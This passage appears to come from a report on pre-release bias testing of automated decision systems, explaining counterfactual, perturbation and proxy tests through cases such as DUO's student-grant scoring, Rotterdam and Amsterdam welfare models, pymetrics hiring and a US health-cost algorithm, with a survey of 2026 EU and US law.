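Mossé and colleagues also require the comparison to involve groups whose treatment matters morally. Few White people go to Howard, so Greg with a Howard degree represents a small and unusual group. Unusual groups can still matter, for example if a tester thinks that Black and White graduates of the same mostly White university deserve the same chances, even if the Black graduates there are not typical of Black applicants. But the unchanged score in the name test is not enough to conclude that race has no effect. The tester would need null results from every comparison that matters, including one between the typical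 universities of each group.

Sex raises the same question of what to hold fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons changed his sex, so the choice between them depends on whether sex discrimination covers norms about whom men and women should love.

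### Letting other traits change with race

In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that an effect of race does not have to hold everything else fixed. The effect is a difference in how a decision-maker would respond to two people or two files, which can differ in more than race. Membership in a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so a file can pair either race with any other traits, even if the combination is unusual.

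Leavitt defines a family of effects. The all-else-equal effect compares the races using the same mix of other traits for both, while the within-race effect uses the mix typical of each race. Suppose 20 per cent of Black applicants and 1 per cent of White applicants went to Howard, and the rest went to the mostly white university. Howard graduates score 70 and the others score 76, regardless of race. The average score is then 0.20 × 70 + 0.80 × 76 = 74.8 for Black applicants and 0.01 × 70 + 0.99 × 76 = 75.9 for White applicants. The within-race effect is therefore a disadvantage of about 1.1 points for Black applicants, although the all-else-equal effect is zero.

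The all-else-equal effect and the within-race effect can also differ in real data. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates, and found an all-else-equal effect indistinguishable from zero but a positive within-race effect.

For the invented lender, the all-else-equal effect of A is zero and the within-race effect is 17 points. When the mix of traits comes from the lender's own applicants, the within-race effect is the gap between the two groups' mean scores, which a tester can compute without any theory of race. That gap reflects every difference between the groups, including ones that might justify different scores. Leavitt therefore also allows mixed effects, which hold some traits equal and let others vary. Some research on US health care, for example, holds patients' health equal across races but lets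 social and economic circumstances differ, because only differences in clinical need or preference are supposed to justify different care. An employer could hold applicants' work experience equal and let the university they attended vary.

### What a tester can report

All sides can accept that replacing Howard raises this résumé's score by 6 points and that changing the name does not affect the score. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say that researchers may study how people respond to a cue, but that this differs from studying how they respond to race. A tester should therefore report the exact edits, what stayed fixed and why. If changing Jamal to Greg did not change the score, concluding that the model does not discriminate by race would go well beyond that finding, and many people would call the conclusion false in this example.

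To call the 6-point difference racial discrimination, the tester also has to explain what connects Howard with race and argue that the model has no good reason to mark its graduates down. An employer might answer that the other university teaches a skill the job requires. Evidence about the courses and the job might settle that dispute, but more runs of the model would not.

Weinberger warns that without causal tests, the law could not distinguish an employer who rejects people because of their race from one who simply dislikes a particular candidate. That is a good reason to keep the tests, but their results still need interpreting. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. If a model had the same quirk, editing the earlobes in a description would change its output, possibly as much as editing race would.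 The output would not show that, of the two traits, only race has long determined how people are treated across society.

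## What tests before release have found and missed in high-stakes systems

Developers rarely publish their pre-release tests, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, auditors and academics who examined systems already affecting people. Their work shows which problems a developer could have found earlier, and with what kind of test.

### Student grants in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to help choose whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the score, which was a simple rule with three inputs and no machine learning. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores, and a high score could lead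 to a home visit from an inspector.

When reporters asked about bias in 2023, a spokesman for DUO answered, "We don't know what a student's background is". DUO had not officially evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012, DutchNews.nl (2023) reported. An investigation then found that DUO's risk score was twice as likely to put students with a non-European migration background in the high-risk group as students of Dutch descent, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

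A perturbation test would have added little here, because anyone who read the rule could see what each input did. DUO lacked a measure of proxy capacity. The national statistics office later counted the students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance, without identifying anyone. DUO could have compared such counts with its rule before the first home visit.

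Holstege and colleagues also tried to find the problem without data on students' backgrounds. Their tool sorts people into clusters with similar features, and at each step splits the cluster in which the risk ratings vary most. They set aside a fifth of the data to check whether the clusters' ratings really differed. Among 214,599 students who received grants in 2014, the tool found three clusters.

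| Typical students in the cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| At university, far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The last two columns match strikingly well, but the first two reveal little new. The tool built its clusters from the same three features as the risk score, so it largely recovered the score's rule. The link to migration background came from the official statistics.

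A causal graph could have shown which criteria widened the gap between students with and without a non-European background. Students aged 23 and over were more likely to have a non-European background, but the rule gave higher scores to younger students, so age may have narrowed the gap while education and distance widened it. It is harder to establish whether any of the three criteria should have been in the rule, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students and had used the score to help select students for checks.

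### Rotterdam's unused test

Rotterdam wrote a bias test for its welfare model but did not use it, the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their predicted risk of breaking the rules and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender and about 20 measures of language. The test was a script in the city's code that checked whether any gender, age group, district or relationship status was over-represented in the top tenth of the ranking. The internal handbook did not mention it. Rotterdam says similar internal checks later uncovered bias, and it suspended the model in 2021.

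Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data and ran a perturbation test. To test gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scored both. They also compared the real men and women, then repeated both steps for the other inputs.

| Characteristic | Comparing the real groups | Changing only that characteristic |
|---|---|---|
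| Being a woman | Mean score 0.01 higher | Mean score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | In the top tenth almost 1.7 times as often as average | 1.09 times as often, with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | In the top tenth almost twice as often as those who had | More than 1.5 times as often |

For gender, the perturbation test revealed more than the city's script would have. Changing gender alone made a person 1.25 times as likely to reach the top tenth, but other inputs partly hid this penalty for being a woman, perhaps because women in the data tended to speak better Dutch. For parents, the perturbation test revealed less than the script would have, because most of their excess came through other inputs, such as having been in a relationship. A tester who ran only the perturbation test would have seen a small effect and missed how often the model picked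 out parents.

When the reporters also changed the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to reach the top tenth as people with good Dutch. Language is a strong proxy for ethnic background among welfare recipients in the Netherlands, and the city eventually agreed that using it was unacceptable. The reporters could have used a causal graph to estimate how much of the gap between ethnic groups came through language, but the city refused to disclose the ethnic make-up of its recipients.

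Some of the altered records behind these results may describe unusual people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model's treatment of young people was based on very few cases. The reporters also had no record of who had broken the rules, so they could show what raised a score but not whether the higher scores were mistaken.

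### Amsterdam's model passes, then fails

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model meant to choose which new welfare applications to investigate, and also assessed its caseworkers. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also avoided postcodes because they could act as proxies, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

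In 2022 the city ran the first version on past applications, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged. The test had no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results broken down by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
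| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row favours non-Dutch applicants and the other three favour Dutch ones. All four results can be true at once because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants were labelled in the data as worth investigating, about 60 per cent compared with 47 per cent of Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure, on the grounds that it spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch nationals to be investigated needlessly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

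The city then retrained the model on reweighted data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. Reweighting removed most of the gap on the historical data. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

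The city used the new version on real applications from June to August 2023. Now the errors fell more often on people with Dutch nationality, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city stopped the pilot in November.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Part of it could be chance, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a fifth of everyone, a 22 per cent difference would be about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost 4 points. The threshold was probably also too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. That would explain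 why the model flagged too many people, but not why the errors moved from one group to another.

Flipping nationality or gender would have changed no score, since neither was an input. A more useful test would have changed each of the 15 features in turn, before and after the reweighting, and measured how well each one predicted nationality. The city could then have seen whether the new model relied less on proxies for nationality or only offset one against another. Offsetting proxies can balance the errors among past applicants but fail to balance them among new ones. A causal graph would also have helped answer this question, although any errors in the caseworkers' labels would have affected its results.

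The city also tested only the groups it had thought of and did not check parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting had made the model's errors fall more heavily on full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing errors by nationality could leave women with a migration background worse off, and that combinations of traits like these would be hard to check.

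### Equal on old data, different in use

Amsterdam's experience resembles a general problem called underspecification. Often, many models fit the training data equally well, and they can be equally accurate on held-out data while relying on different features.

Suppose that everyone from a listed district applied to the invented lender on an old paper form, and nobody else did. Let F = 1 for the old form. These two models then give every past applicant the same score:

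S₁ = 40 + 0.5I − 20N

S₂ = 40 + 0.5I − 20F.

Training could produce either model or a mixture of the two, depending on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the process. Comparing accuracy, error rates or group averages on the old files cannot tell them apart. After the lender withdraws the form, the first model still has a 17-point gap between the groups' mean scores, while the second no longer penalises anyone for the district and its gap falls to 5 points.

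A perturbation test can distinguish the models before release. If the tester changes only the form, the first model's score stays the same and the second's moves by 20. The altered record combines a listed district with a new form. That combination looks impossible in the historical data, but people who apply after the change will have it.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that underspecification affects real models. They trained several networks to detect eye disease, changing only the random starting point. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera not used in the training data. A developer who tests a model and then retrains it before release has not tested the model that goes into use. This concern applies to Rotterdam, which retrained its model every year. It also applies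 to medical imaging, where one network may come to depend on scanner and hospital shortcuts and another may not, even if both score equally well on test data from the same source as their training data.

### Four million job applications

A simpler reason group comparisons can fail is that the tester has combined results that should be analyzed separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of hiring algorithms in use, shows how much this can hide. It covers about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by one company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. For each position, a model compared an applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommended the applicant or did not.

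The company knew about the risk and tried to remove bias from each model before release. Outside researchers it funded had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. In US practice, adverse impact usually means an impact ratio below 0.8 (the four-fifths rule) together with a statistically significant difference. The company's own published analysis, which pooled all positions, found no adverse impact.

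Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, which gives impact ratios of 0.91 and 0.90. They then tested each position separately, correcting for the number of tests.

| | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
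| The group's applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| The group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, gives 26 and 15 per cent as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions as often as the most favoured group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

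Pooling hides such gaps because they can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a warehouse job, and a model recommends 70 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. Another 1,000 from each group apply for an office job, and the model recommends 30 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. The pooled rate is 50 per cent for both groups, so the impact ratio is 1. But the ratio is 0.71 for the warehouse job, where group B is disadvantaged, and 0.60 for the office job, where group A is.

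The study's counts are probably too low, because only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race and the researchers could not test positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. But they had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so their results do not show that the employers broke the law, or that the applicants who would have gone forward were as well qualified as those who did.

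The study also measures only outcomes, not which features of the games produced them. A perturbation test could begin to identify those features, because the models always give the same output for the same input. The researchers relied on this consistency when they ran 939 applicants through 495 models to see whether anyone would fail all of them, and nobody did. With the same access, a tester could alter one feature of a person's play, such as a measure of risk-taking, and see which models' outputs changed. The tester would then need to know how that feature differs between racial groups and whether it matters for the job.

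### When the label is wrong

The pymetrics models learned to recognise people who resembled an employer's current staff. That resemblance is a label proxy for doing the job well. If past hiring favoured one group, a model can reproduce the preference while predicting its labels without error. No perturbation test will expose this fault. The clearest example of it comes from US health care.

Health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity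 would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Two hypothetical patients have the same five chronic conditions. One received $10,000 of care last year. The other struggled to get appointments and received $6,000 of care. A model that uses last year's costs to predict next year's estimates about $10,000 for the first and $6,000 for the second, and both predictions turn out to be right. If the programme admits everyone whose predicted costs are above $8,000, only the first patient gets in.

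In a perturbation test, changing the patients' race has no effect if race is not an input. Raising the second patient's past costs to $10,000 raises the prediction, as it should in a model of costs. Every output is a reasonable prediction of cost, which is what the developer chose to predict, and the tester compares these predictions only with each other, not with the patients' actual need.

An ordinary accuracy check fails for the same reason. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. To find the fault, Obermeyer and colleagues had to use data on how ill patients were, which the algorithm did not predict, and compare the two groups at the same score. A causal graph would have helped only if its author had drawn need and cost as separate variables, with an arrow from access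 to cost, and anyone able to draw that graph would already suspect the label.

The developer could have made the comparison before release, since the health records already existed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a way to compare candidate labels on small samples. It used 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as labels. The method can help developers choose only among labels that someone has already recorded.

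This problem is harder in welfare models because nothing like a blood test exists to check their labels against. Amsterdam's labels came from past investigations and, as the city admitted, depended on subjective judgement. Rotterdam's labels did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, and the city had chosen the people they covered partly through anonymous tips and themed campaigns, such as one on all the young men in a particular neighbourhood. The best substitute for such a test is a random sample of cases. Rotterdam had one but did not keep it separate from the other cases when it trained the model.

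### What the law requires before use

As of December 2026, none of the main general laws on AI or hiring in the EU or the US requires developers to run counterfactual or proxy tests. The most specific law requires impact ratios, and the others leave the choice of method largely to the developer.

The EU's AI Act classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and test the system before release against measures they have defined in advance. The Act does not specify these measures, but it allows providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues describe developers' duties under the Act as mostly self-regulatory, and note that it is still unclear how this permission to use sensitive data fits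 with EU privacy law.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool without a recent independent audit that reports impact ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity. A vendor may supply data from several employers for the audit. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to pool these data, so a tool could pass while having adverse impact in hundreds of positions. They also cite research showing that many employers decide for themselves that the law does not apply to them.

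California relies on its existing discrimination law. Under rules in force since October 2025, employers remain responsible for what an automated system does, and a court may consider whether they tested it for bias and how well. This gives employers a reason to test, although the rules don't require it. In July 2026, lawmakers were considering bills that would require employers and developers to test, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

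Colorado's 2024 AI law required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and impact assessments, but it also did not name a test. The state's draft insurance regulation, which is based on comparing a model's weights with and without the protected attribute, came closer to a proxy test than any of these laws, but it covers only insurance.

Colorado postponed its AI law from February to June 2026 to leave time for revising it. The EU's AI Act was originally due to apply to high-risk systems such as these from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027. The original texts therefore don't reliably show which duties already apply.

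US federal policy has moved away from measuring outcomes. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On June 4, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, replaced its enforcement plan with one that follows the order, K-12 Dive reported. Five days later, the Justice Department concluded in a legal opinion that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The department also concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unlawful, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026).

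The Civil Rights Act has not changed, however. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under the Act, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Justice Department has misread the law, which forbids a disparity only when the needs of the job do not justify it. In credit, the revised federal rule covers neutral criteria only when a lender intends them as proxies.

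Under the department's opinion, according to JURIST, workers would have to trace a disparity to one particular policy and show that the employer had another option that worked just as well. An impact ratio for a whole model cannot meet that standard. Setting one feature to the same value for everyone can come close. For the invented lender, giving all applicants the same district reduces the gap from 17 points to 5. If courts adopt the department's view, claimants may most need evidence from tests like this, which no law requires, but few claimants will have access to the model.

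### After a developer finds a proxy

The obvious response is to delete the feature, which sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly, as it did when Sharma removed education from a model of Californian incomes. A lender that wants to preserve more accuracy can try Sharma's feature adjuster instead.

Deleting an input is less effective when many others carry the same information. Rotterdam changed its selection of variables four times and still could not remove the bias. The model had about 20 language measures, as well as caseworkers' estimates of how soon someone would find a job, which tended to be worse for people who had not passed the language requirement.

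Measuring accuracy against a biased label can also overstate what is lost by removing a feature. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when the label is biased, leaving out a feature can make predictions of the label worse but predictions of the true outcome better. For instance, if police patrol some districts more heavily, the district helps predict arrests but may do little to predict who commits crimes. A developer who measures accuracy against arrest records would keep the district, even though removing it could improve predictions of crime.

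When a model's bias comes from its label, the remedy is to choose a better label. The maker of the health algorithm confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health. This reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It is the most successful repair among these cases, and it did not require finding a feature responsible for the bias.

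The Dutch agencies stopped using predictive models. DUO now chooses students for home visits at random. The effect on detection is unknown because the agency never measured whether its score worked. Rotterdam's figures allow a rough estimate for welfare. Random checks there found some breach of the rules in about 21 per cent of cases, and the city judged its model to be 50 per cent better than chance. If that means the model finds 50 per cent more breaches than random selection, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 with the model and 210 without it. Random selection would miss about 105 more breaches, some of them honest mistakes, but the city would no longer single out people with poor Dutch.

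Finding the problem late costs far more. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The Dutch government has set aside €80 million for students whom DUO wrongly selected, and half of that will go to running the scheme, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. About 10,000 students who had to pay fines or return grants can claim €2,000 each, and another 12,000 who only had a home visit can claim €500. The government will also pay some students who did live with their parents, because it considers the evidence against them unlawful.

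Withdrawing a model does not always remove the bias. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own measurements were more likely to wrongly flag women and people with Dutch nationality.
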